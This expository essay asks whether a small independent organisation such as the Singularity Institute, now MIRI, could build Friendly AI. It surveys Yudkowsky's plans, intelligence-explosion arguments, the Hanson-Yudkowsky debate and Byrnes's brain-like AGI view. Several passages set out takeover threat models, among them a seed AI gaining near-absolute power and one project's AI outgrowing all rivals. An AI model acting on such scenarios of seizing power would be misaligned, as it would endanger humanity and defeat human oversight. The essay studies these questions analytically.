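# Can a small independent organisation build friendly AI without academia and industry?

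## The question and the organisation that raised it

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a superhuman artificial intelligence whose designers have made sure that its goals are good for humanity and will stay that way. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 to build such a system. The institute was a small charity with no university or company behind it. Since 2013 it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It no longer plans to build superhuman AI and now campaigns for everyone else to stop trying to build it. People who follow the field still disagree about whether the original plan could have worked and whether another small group could carry it out today.

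The founders reasoned that humanity would get a Friendly AI only if somebody built one, so they set up an organisation to do it. On its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. When the institute became a tax-exempt charity in April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the charity's long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the "seed AI" that would become the first AI to surpass human intelligence. A seed AI is a first program of modest ability, built to improve its own design repeatedly.

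In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI described its founding goal in 2000 a little differently, as getting to smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. The two accounts are compatible. According to the *Timeline*, Yudkowsky came to see between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The word "Friendly" was on the tax forms from the start, but the fear that later made it so important seems to have grown over those years.

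Yudkowsky still planned to build a friendly AI in 2011, when the mathematician John Baez interviewed him about his goals. He said he would first write a book on rationality and then study mathematics for at least a year. After that he would work on the decision theory of self-modifying systems, finish it, implement it and run the AI. He conceded that part of this might be an idealistic dream.

The theory Yudkowsky had in mind concerns an AI that rewrites its own program. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not now want people to die. By the same reasoning, an AI that can foresee the effects of a change to itself should reject any change that would spoil its goals. Yudkowsky could not turn this into a formal argument, and part of the obstacle was Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It implies that a consistent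 proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. An AI that adopts a new version of itself only after proving the new version's reasoning sound therefore could not approve even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky told Baez that he did not yet know how to solve this problem. The second and third steps of the plan, implementing the theory and running the AI, could not begin until someone had worked out the theory.

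The Singularity Institute had already broadened its official language. In its strategic plan of the same year, it said its purpose was to ensure that the effects of advanced machine intelligence benefit society, and it listed academic outreach and a wide community of supporters among the ways to achieve this.

### The institute since 2000

The institute spent its first years around Atlanta, where it began work in 2001 on Flare, a programming language for AI, and cancelled it in 2003. In 2005 it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. From 2006 to 2012 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, while Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on rationality that won a wide following. When it changed its name in 2013, it also narrowed its work to mathematical research, and from 2018 it kept much of that research private by default. After a change of leadership in 2023 it turned towards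 policy and public communication. At the end of the following year, MIRI (2024) reported several new teams and a little over two years of financial reserves. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A year later Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) were still recruiting for the cause in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. MIRI now holds that its earlier efforts failed to prevent an emergency, that human extinction is the default outcome, and that all AI development should stop until someone has solved alignment, the technical problem of giving an AI the right goals.

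### Terms

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length document from the institute's first year as a charity, is the fullest early account of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky applied the term to any AI able to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however far beyond that point it might go. He ruled out safeguards that depend on limiting the AI's intelligence or feeding it false beliefs, arguing that they might work for a while but would fail in the long run. He split the design problem into content (getting a particular decision right), acquisition (enabling the AI to learn what is right) and structure (making the AI want to learn it). He considered only structure specific to Friendly AI, because any capable AI has to acquire knowledge and make correct decisions. Yudkowsky has since called everything he produced in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, so the details of this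 design carry little authority. But he kept the requirement that good goals survive self-improvement, which he explained to Baez ten years after the paper.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of the intellectual work that humans can. The boundary has always been vague. In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin admitted that the term had no full definition. They settled for describing systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control and can solve varied, complex problems in varied contexts. An AGI may or may not be Friendly, and if it stays near the human level, much of the early institute's reasoning would not apply to it.

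That reasoning depended on an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. In the version in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, a feedback loop starts once a machine surpasses humans at designing AI. The machine then improves its own intelligence faster and better than people could, and each improvement makes it better at the next. "Foom" is slang for the same event, familiar from a 2008 online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who was sceptical that AIs could improve themselves very quickly.

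Compute is the amount of calculation used to make or run an AI system, and also the hardware that performs it. Engineers measure the calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. This status is temporary. In December 2026, in *AI #197*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

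### What "build", "small" and "independent" can mean

The answer to "Can a small independent organisation build Friendly AI?" could be yes or no, depending on what three of its words mean.

Building friendly AI may mean supplying the theory: a group could work out how to give an AI stable, good goals and hand the result to whoever is making the machine. The institute intended to do this from the beginning, alongside its own project. When it announced its charitable status in 2001, it said it was starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects, and in June of that year it published design guidelines for them. This work doesn't need a large computer, and it may produce no software for a long time. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky complained that his peers had no category for a researcher who intended to build an AGI but was still trying to understand the whole problem and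 wasn't ready to write code, and that such a researcher lost status by admitting it.

Building can also mean making the working system. For today's models, that mainly means training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model performs well on a very large body of data. Yudkowsky pictured something closer to conventional software engineering. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he published in January 2000, set out a technical path that began with the Flare programming language and an architecture for AI, with the future institute providing the administrative backbone. By September he had declared large parts of the plan obsolete, but he clearly meant the project to produce a working system.

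Finally, "build" may mean "build first". *Creating Friendly AI* takes as its default case a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and potentially gains nearly absolute physical power over the world. Yudkowsky chose this case partly as a cautious engineering assumption, but he also thought it the most likely outcome. If he was right, a group that completes a Friendly AI one month after someone else completes an unfriendly one has achieved nothing. If AI instead improves over years and many systems share the world, a Friendly AI that arrives second or tenth could still do much good. How much a small group has to accomplish therefore depends on whether an intelligence explosion is coming, which is disputed.

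An organisation can be small in staff or in funding. The early Singularity Institute was small in both. It used volunteers to supplement its staff and appointed a volunteer coordinator in 2002. Safe Superintelligence Inc., founded in 2024, has few staff but billions of dollars of investment. An argument that a few gifted people can outthink a large laboratory may support both organisations, but an argument about the price of hardware counts far more against the institute than against the company.

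"Independent" is the loosest of the three words. It covers at least five degrees of separation from the rest of the world:

1. The group takes no outside capital. It lives on its founders' money or its own earnings, so no donor or investor can end the work by walking away.
2. The group rents no hardware. It owns the machines on which it trains and runs its system.
3. The group uses no published research and no open-weight models, which are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
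4. The group employs nobody who trained elsewhere. It teaches its own researchers and hires none from universities or companies.
5. The group submits to no outside review. Nobody beyond its own staff inspects the system or has the power to delay it.

The Singularity Institute met some of these conditions and failed others. It was far from academia in one respect, since Yudkowsky never attended college, as Horgan mentions in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. But the institute depended on donations. The Atkinses paid for its start, and in the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel led a campaign that matched other people's donations up to $100,000. Its central idea came from Good and its hardest technical problem from a published theorem. One collaborator, whom Yudkowsky described as a better mathematician than himself, worked with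 him in the summers and studied at Stanford for the rest of the year. The question of rented hardware hardly arose, because the institute never had a superhuman system to train.

The institute chose to be almost fully independent of outside review. It asked academics and futurists for comments on *Creating Friendly AI*, but it was free to ignore them. Yudkowsky expected any AI rules Congress might adopt to be completely unworkable. Bill Hibbard, an early critic, thought this attitude a serious mistake. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the institute had failed to see how much safe AI would depend on the political process. His objection applies even to a group with enough money and expertise to build the system, because without outside review everyone else might have to take the group's word that the system is safe.

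Nobody can realistically be fully independent in all five respects. Every researcher relies on published mathematics, and even a team that wrote all its own code would still buy its chips from industry. The more practical question is whether a group that belongs to no university or large company can build friendly AI while drawing on both. The answer depends on how much the group must draw on them and what these suppliers can demand in return.

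The debate has three main positions. Yudkowsky's original view was that a small, able group can build Friendly AI itself and should, because larger projects will not take enough care over the AI's goals. His critics reply that advanced AI takes money, hardware and expertise that only universities and companies have, so a small group working alone will fail or arrive too late. Others would have small groups work on safety while better-funded organisations build the AI. The critics' argument is stronger against a small group that tries to train the system and finish first than against one that wants only to supply the theory. The critics and those who favour dividing the work may largely agree about the second kind of group.

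## The case that a small independent group can build it

Yudkowsky never set out his case for a small team as one argument. He made the parts of it in different places between 2000 and 2013, and together they come to five premises:

1. AGI lacks a few deep insights more than it lacks labour or hardware. The clearest version comes from a public debate in 2011, whose transcript Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) printed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.
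2. A seed AI does most of the later work itself, so the starting team need not be large. Yudkowsky added this thought to *The Plan to Singularity* after the institute's founding and examined it at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).
3. Safety must shape the design from the start, and nobody can add it later to someone else's system. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky accordingly treated benevolence as a matter of design features and cognitive architecture.
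4. Mainstream AI research is not working on that problem and does not reward the people who do. This is the complaint of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*.
5. It is easier for one capable group to complete a task than for anyone to persuade the whole world. The source is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for a book Oxford University Press brought out in 2008.

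The premises about insight and self-improvement concern whether a small group can succeed. The other three are reasons for it to try rather than leave the job to a university or a company.

### From an industry to a private team

Yudkowsky did not start out believing in small teams. In June 1999, a year before the institute existed, someone on a mailing list asked whether he had begun to build the AI he had been describing online. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, replied that he needed three things first: massive hardware, open-source volunteers who could write a new kind of software, and the will of the computer community. (Open-source programmers work on code that anyone may read and change.)

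He even worried that Intel might lose its reason to make faster chips, because he thought Microsoft's programs no longer used all the computing power Intel could supply. His remedy was "scalable software", programs that get qualitatively better, not just faster, on more powerful machines. To keep Intel in business, word processors and accounting programs would have to be scalable too, so he was designing a programming language for writing such software. He thought he had to support the semiconductor industry first, so he was far from believing that a few people could build an AI by themselves.

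*The Plan to Singularity* was just as broad. Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) might destroy humanity first. He doubted that a private effort could move that fast and wrote that "it'll take an industry". His model was the World Wide Web, where small teams had written the core technology and the rest of the world had supplied the content. Volunteers would build the core AI architecture in the open, as they had built the Linux operating system. Its first commercial use would be as an intelligent debugger that helped programmers find mistakes. Companies would adopt it to cut their software costs, and this adoption would bring in more volunteers, private experiments and computing power for improving the AI.

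In the same document, Yudkowsky flatly denied what became his first premise. He wrote in 2000 that building a mind takes a tremendous amount of original coding and design, not just a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, and that a project working alone would use up its resources writing and debugging a few simple algorithms. He did plan for a small institute at the centre of the effort, with one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen staff once it had a major sponsor. He thought funding at that level would probably be enough given unlimited time, but perhaps not by 2005 or 2010, so he wanted an industry partly because of the deadline.

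When Yudkowsky declared much of *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete, he reversed most of this. He now thought an AI industry might be unnecessary. The institute no longer planned to use open-source methods, and a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, which replaced the long sequence of technologies. He credited the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources, and kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected. He cited no experiment or working program. He later disowned all his work from 2002 and before, so the case for a small team has to rest on his later arguments.

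### Insight and self-improvement

In the 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe the future he had in mind. In this scenario, a programming team much like the AGI projects of the day has some new deep insights. The team belongs to no university or company, but it combines its own insights with many that other scientists have already published. After working for a while in its basement, it produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion follows.

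Yudkowsky argued that such a team could keep up with everyone else, because AI projects at the time tended to write their own code and use very little of what other projects had learned, apart from an occasional published library. He compared them to species, which share genes only among their own members. An AI project seemed to lose little by cutting itself off from the others, whereas a country that cut itself off from world trade would soon fall behind. Hanson thought a takeover by a team in a basement very unlikely, because in his view innovation mostly accumulates from many small contributions.

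Two years later Yudkowsky wrote that he had moved significantly towards thinking that a widely shared intelligence explosion was not completely unthinkable. He cited the faster improvement of chess programs once programmers shared their code, and Hanson's argument that successful AI methods would crowd out the many incompatible designs of the day. He still expected a local explosion, in which a single project pulls far ahead of the rest, but he now based that expectation mainly on how much an AI would gain from improving itself.

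Yudkowsky discussed this using a quantity from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons produced by each existing neutron. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For an AI, *k* stands for the return on the effort it puts into improving itself. In Yudkowsky's pessimistic case, returns are logarithmic. An AI that invests an amount of work *w* gains log(*w*), and if it reinvests the gain it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* at 100 and natural logarithms, the successive results are 4.605, 4.650 and 4.651, so the process stalls almost at once, and humans would have to make every further improvement themselves. If *k* were well above 1, a small team would only have to build the first version that could sustain its own growth. Nobody knew the value of *k* in 2013, and Yudkowsky presented the question as an open problem.

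Yudkowsky described two extreme outcomes. In the local one, there are few leading projects, they publish little, and their designs differ too much for them to trade improvements. One project finds a better algorithm that pushes its AI past *k* = 1. The AI spreads over more hardware while remaining a single agent, and a late surge in ability turns a seven-day lead into a gap that no rival can close. In the global outcome, many projects use similar designs and sell each other their improvements, so laggards catch up cheaply and no single AI can outgrow the rest. High enough returns would produce the local outcome regardless of other conditions. If some trick gave its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would be likely to find it in that time. Yudkowsky thought this example implausibly extreme, but he expected a weaker version of it.

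However, the project that pulls ahead in a local explosion could just as well belong to a government or a large company as to a small group. Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that, to win, a well-intentioned project would most need the smartest researchers if better algorithms confer a larger advantage than better hardware, and the most computing power if hardware confers the larger advantage. The case for a small team depends on algorithms conferring the larger advantage, and the paper leaves open whether they do.

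He also asked how capable an AI has to be before it can take over its own improvement. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so in principle a very simple process can design a mind, though by one estimate selection went through between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms to do it. At the other extreme, he imagined an AI as good at computer science as the mathematician John von Neumann, running faster than a human and in many copies. If that AI could not design a better one, people couldn't either. Yudkowsky's median guess was that an intelligence explosion would take much more than an improved optimising compiler (a program that rewrites other programs to run faster) but significantly less than the von Neumann-level AI. He admitted that he based this guess mostly on ignorance.

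He also allowed that an AI might do no better than chance at designing AI, as mice would at redesigning mice, until it could do real computer science. In that case, human researchers would have to develop the system to that level themselves, which would be bad for a small team.

### The cost of building it safely

A team that wants its AI to be Friendly will probably limit the AI's self-improvement on purpose. It may hold back some changes until the AI can prove that each change it makes to itself is correct and understands itself well enough to preserve the important features of its design. Yudkowsky called this a significant handicap against less careful competitors, which could persist even if the careful project had more hardware or smarter researchers. The handicap would shrink if the team could show that some kinds of change can never cause a disaster, because the AI could then make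 those changes early.

The argument has a serious internal tension, because a small team needs the seed AI to take over the work early, but the need for safety delays that point. People then have to do work that self-improvement was supposed to save them, and a careful group has to do more of it than its rivals.

Yudkowsky accepted the handicap because he thought good goals were close to all-or-nothing. He pointed out that dialling nine-tenths of his phone number correctly does not connect you to someone who is 90 per cent similar to him. Likewise, an AI with most human values but one vital part missing might produce a future worth nothing to us. If he is right, a few corrections cannot make a powerful system roughly safe if its designers ignored the problem. His reasoning was theoretical, though, and in 2013 there was no superhuman system to test it on.

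The charge that mainstream researchers neglected the problem was easier to support at the time. In the chapter he drafted in 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would benefit greatly if brilliant young scientists interested in Friendly AI could apply for grants to study it full-time for several years. He expected that most AI researchers would not want to make an unfriendly AI. But they had little reason to spend a career on preventing one. That was a good argument for an organisation that would pay people to work on the theory. The argument that the same organisation also had to build the AI depends on the claim that nobody can add safety afterwards.

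### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky sorted plans for avoiding a catastrophe by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group doesn't cooperate. A majoritarian strategy works if most members of a large group, such as voters, countries or AI researchers, cooperate. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, will and money to finish a particular task.

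He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but he considered it vastly easier than bringing about a global political change. People who want a majoritarian strategy have to spend decades building a movement, and they overestimate their chances because history books concentrate on the movements that succeeded. But a local strategy is not necessarily a small one, since a hundred million dollars was a thousand times what Thiel's campaign for the institute had offered to match.

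Yudkowsky argued that which strategy can work for AI depends on facts about AI that nobody can choose. If no single AI can do catastrophic damage on a global scale, researchers could copy each other's successes, legislators could make them report how they keep their systems friendly, and a majority of well-behaved AIs might be enough. But if a single AI can destroy humanity and no AI can stop people from building more, every builder would have to get it right every time. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs turns up sooner or later. AIs that stay below some fixed level of ability would not help, because they could not stop anyone from building one above it.

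Yudkowsky considered a third possibility the most likely, that the first AI to cross some threshold decides the outcome for everyone. As a precedent, he pointed to humans, who are very close relatives of chimpanzees but crossed the important thresholds slightly earlier and ended up with all the technology. In such a world only one group has to succeed, and only once, which makes a local strategy possible in principle. But it must succeed at its first attempt, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky called this the difficult local scenario and planned for it. He thought that if AI turned out to improve without sharp jumps, people could switch to a majoritarian strategy and the preparation would still have been useful. That makes sense for work on theory, but a group that had spent its money on being first would have less to show for it.

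### Byrnes's version without the giant computer

By 2025 most people who worked on AI safety thought the basement story was very unlikely or already refuted. The leading systems were large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge quantities of text in data centres that a small charity could never afford. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a version of the story. Steven Byrnes studies how to make AI safe if it works like the human brain. He expects that LLMs will never become AGI, however much computing power their makers add, and that somebody will eventually discover a different kind of learning algorithm that does.

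Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of roughly a hundred million repeating units with a similar layered structure, and he regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome. The design has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and people invented farming, science and computers without any change to it. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that LLMs lack it. Neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the algorithm without success, and he hopes they don't find it until somebody knows how to make it safe.

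Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system from scratch to think at a human level and speed. He also puts the requirement at a thousandth of the compute used to train LLMs in 2022. His benchmark is OpenAI's GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his estimate is roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A commenter on his essay put a human brain's lifetime computation at very roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about fifteen times as much, and estimated that this would cost around $200,000 on rented machines. Even if Byrnes is too optimistic by a factor of ten or so, a small organisation could pay for the training. It would also have little need for investors, because it would not have to keep buying hardware.

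He also expects that once the new method does anything that looks impressive and general, another 0 to 30 person-years of research will be enough to reach superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at figuring things out in essentially every field. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the same step takes millions of person-years. He estimates that the step would take at most two years, or no time at all if the training run that first produced impressive, general results also reached superintelligence.

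Byrnes differs from Yudkowsky on self-improvement. He uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. People who expect LLMs to reach superintelligence quickly think the difficulty is high and rising but the effort is rising faster, with AI supplying much of it. Byrnes thinks that with the right algorithm the difficulty will be low, so even a small effort will produce rapid growth. Self-improvement might speed this up further, but the decisive step will have happened by the time an AI is excellent at AI research. His argument therefore depends almost entirely on the premise about missing insights and does not need the seed AI.

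The obvious objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes associates this reasoning with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to improve more smoothly. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely come many years later than they could have, but he gives examples, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Proving it would bring a million dollars and lasting fame, but nobody had done so when he wrote, and the proof might still look simple once someone finds it. His strongest reply is that the cortex shows that a learning algorithm with the right abilities exists.

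These replies show that an undiscovered method is possible. They are much weaker evidence that it is cheap to run or that a small group will find it, and some readers doubted that the cortex uses an unknown algorithm. One noted that several rival designs for language models had matched the standard one without substantially beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale.

A commenter addressed as Ryan offered a stronger objection. He argued that an incomplete, inefficient version of the new method would come before the complete, efficient one, and that the groups with the largest computers would be able to get useful work out of it first, perhaps by combining it with LLMs. He expected that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much bigger cluster would have automated large parts of AI research. He added that a simple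 idea can still take a great deal of work. The core of a modern LLM would fit in a thirty-page guide, but getting from there to current systems took years of research.

Byrnes answered that a brain-like system would do nothing impressive until it was nearly finished, so the owners of large clusters would have no useful early version to exploit. Another reader objected that evolution works in small steps that must each be useful by themselves, so the brain might contain some twenty separate innovations. A third sided with Byrnes, arguing that although engineers developed the steam engine gradually, someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may get no motion until the last piece is in place. Nobody in the exchange could settle the point, because it depends on the structure of an algorithm that none of them knew. Byrnes returned to the question in 2026, after studying where the efficiency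 gains in LLMs come from, and said he stood by his essay.

Even if Byrnes is right about everything, his argument supports the institute's original plan less than it may seem to. He thinks most of the work comes before the new method looks relevant, and a scattered community of researchers who publish openly is now doing that work. Whoever completes the method can also draw on some 100,000 papers about the brain. More importantly, Byrnes expects the resulting AI to be harder to make safe than an LLM, and he regards the people trying to invent it as part of the problem. He argues that a small group could build superhuman AI, and he fears that one will do so before anybody knows how to make it Friendly.

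### If current methods reach AGI

Byrnes acknowledges that he may be wrong about LLMs. If systems like today's become AGI, a small team can't rely on the premise that the field mainly lacks insight. New ideas would still matter, but the team would also need the computing power to use them. By the reasoning in Yudkowsky's footnote, anyone who wanted a careful project to win should then want it to have the most hardware.

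The premise about self-improvement is a little stronger. LLMs may well come to do most of the research on their successors, as *AI 2027* forecasts. But in Bostrom's formula this is a case of great effort overcoming great difficulty, and the effort runs on the machines of whoever owns the largest data centres. An AI that takes over the research helps the group that already has that AI, so it does not follow that the starting team can be small.

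Developers may still have to design a system for safety from the beginning, because their choices during training could give an LLM goals that outsiders might be unable to correct afterwards. If so, people who care about safety have a reason to work where the training happens rather than in a small independent group. If outsiders can make a finished model safe, the group has no need to build its own.

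In this scenario, it is no longer true that nobody works on the problem. Byrnes estimates that more than 95 per cent of the people in AI alignment, safety and governance expect LLMs to lead smoothly to superintelligence, and he names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among their employers. On the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, he had to scroll through twenty posts to find one that was not about LLMs and did not assume that they would scale that far. If he is right about brain-like AI, the complaint that nobody works on the problem still has force, because most of the field is studying the wrong kind of system. Employing people to work on the problem does not show that the companies do the work well or would act on bad news.

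The argument that holds up best is that funding one project may still be easier than changing the policy of every government, although the project would now have to be very large. MIRI itself has switched to a political strategy. MIRI (2025) reported a communications team of roughly seven full-time employees, including Yudkowsky, and planned to enlarge it in 2026. In the chapter he drafted in 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that halting a dangerous technology tends to require a unanimous strategy, which he considered impossible. That judgement is too pessimistic if AGI takes enormous data centres, because only a handful of companies and governments would have to agree to stop. It is about right if, as Byrnes believes, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method is known, because every one of them would have to hold back.

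## The case that it takes the wider field's resources and expertise

Yudkowsky's early critics doubted him for different reasons. Hanson thought it very unlikely that any small team, however gifted, could pull ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools. Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that the Singularity Institute in particular was the wrong organisation to trust with the job. Hanson's argument counts against every group with a plan like the institute's, whereas a better-run group could answer Karnofsky's criticism.

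### Hanson's UberTool

Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, in posts the two later collected, by imagining a company called UberTool. He noted that people use tools to improve other tools, as engineers use computers to design faster computer chips. When a few kinds of tool help one another in a short, tight loop, they may all improve quickly, but these bursts usually end soon. Hanson counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

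He then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist who has received UberTool's business plan. The company has found a set of tools that it believes can improve one another exceptionally fast, and it plans to spend millions of dollars on repeated rounds of improvement. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep the main advances for its own tool developers. It will work in private until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries, and so more or less take over the world. Success would be worth so much that even a tiny chance of it might justify an investment. Hanson asks what could persuade an investor that UberTool has that chance.

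The person he knew who had come closest to such a plan was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would improve rapidly and make their users more capable, including at building tools. He then led a skilled team on this work for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools did not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

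Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and he doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software. He therefore asked why anyone who would reject UberTool's plan should believe that a small team of AIs, or a single AI, could do the same thing.

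### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky at first did not believe that anyone could take over the world with a mouse. He took the comparison more seriously after reading the start of Engelbart's paper, but he agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried, because a mouse does little to improve the mind that has to design the next mouse. If every click had raised the user's IQ by a point, he wrote, a takeover might have been a real possibility.

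Engelbart expected computers to help people think, but Yudkowsky argued that most thinking happens in parts of the brain that people can't access through a keyboard. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of a writer's effort that goes into struggling with the typewriter, a word processor would make writers only 2 per cent more productive when he expected 20 per cent.

Gains from self-improvement can shrink quickly with each round. Yudkowsky imagined an optimising compiler that makes programs run 20 per cent faster, and whose makers run it on its own code. The faster compiler has time to find a few more improvements, so a second pass brings the total gain to 24 per cent and a third to 24.8, but the total can never exceed 25. Each round adds a fifth of the previous round's gain, so in Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison *k* is 0.2, far below the 1 that a chain reaction needs.

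Working alone makes the problem worse. Suppose UberTool produces 1 per cent of the technical progress it uses and gets the rest from the outside world. If it becomes 50 per cent better at its own share, its overall progress speeds up by only half of 1 per cent. To speed up overall progress by half, it would have to become 51 times as productive at its own share. It also has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and it cannot improve what it buys. Yudkowsky advised that a company with no realistic hope of beating the world "may as well join it".

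He thought a self-improving AI could escape these limits because, as a mind, it could take over more and more of the intellectual work that outside engineers do. Its improvements would then apply to a growing share of the progress it depends on. This is a good reply to the comparison with Engelbart, but it applies only once the AI can do the engineers' work. Until then, the small team depends on progress made by outside engineers, as UberTool does.

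In the 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat had already tried something like this with EURISKO, a program that solved problems with rules of thumb and could rewrite those rules, including the rules for rewriting rules. It became champion of a war game called *Traveller* without having played a human before, and people also applied it to circuit design. Then it ran out of useful changes to make to itself, and Lenat couldn't get it to improve further. Yudkowsky thought it stalled because it lacked insight, since it changed its rules either blindly or by following simple procedures.

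Lenat went on to Cyc, a project to give machines a huge store of common-sense knowledge, much of it written by hand. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on it, while Hanson defended it in a post called "I Heart Cyc". If a capable AI mainly needs a great mass of knowledge, it makes sense for many people to gather and trade it, but if it mainly needs a better way of thinking, a few people might find one. EURISKO could have failed for lack of either.

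Hanson and Yudkowsky did agree about what would let one competitor get far ahead of the others. Hanson listed more than a dozen factors. For instance, a lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller when competitors can copy each other or need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added others, including how quickly a competitor can turn its output into more productive capacity.

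Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily, and he took this as a good sign. Yudkowsky conceded that in computing no individual, group or country had managed to turn a lead into lasting dominance. He still expected AI to be different, but neither man could calculate how large a lead an AI project would gain.

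### Was Watson a fair example?

People who thought advanced AI needed a large organisation often pointed to IBM's Watson, which in February 2011 beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson combined more than a hundred techniques for analysing a clue, finding possible answers and judging which was most likely right, and it did not seem to owe its success to any single insight. It ran on 90 servers and searched a store of text that included Wikipedia. IBM had backed the project for several years, with help from researchers at several universities, and the Singularity Institute had no comparable resources.

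This supports part of Hanson's case, since Watson relied on many modest methods that a whole field had developed and on text that a great many people had written. But its core team had only about twenty researchers, close to the couple of dozen staff Yudkowsky had hoped for in *The Plan to Singularity*. On this evidence, a small group lacked money and hardware more than people, because IBM's larger advantages were money to pay researchers for years before they had results and the machines they needed. The text was easier to get, since anyone could download Wikipedia.

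More people don't always help. In his reply about Engelbart, Yudkowsky retold a story about the shutdown menu in Windows Vista. 43 people at Microsoft had a say in it, and after more than a year of arguing they had a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. The story is about a badly run project rather than AI, but it is a fair reason not to judge a project by its headcount.

Watson is a poor guide to what AGI would take. IBM built it for one narrow task, and its engineers could mostly combine and refine existing methods. Yudkowsky was talking about a machine that nobody knew how to build, and he thought the field lacked essential ideas for it. Watson's success doesn't show that the field now has those ideas, or that only a corporation could find them. But it does make it harder to believe that a team could succeed with the right idea and little else, and Engelbart's case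 suggests the same, since he had the right ideas and they were not enough.

### Goertzel's case for experiments first

Goertzel, who was for a time the institute's director of research, objected to the order in which it planned to work. The only research he directed there was OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. The institute and his company, Novamente, provided the project's first funding in 2008. After a change of leadership, the institute decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus.

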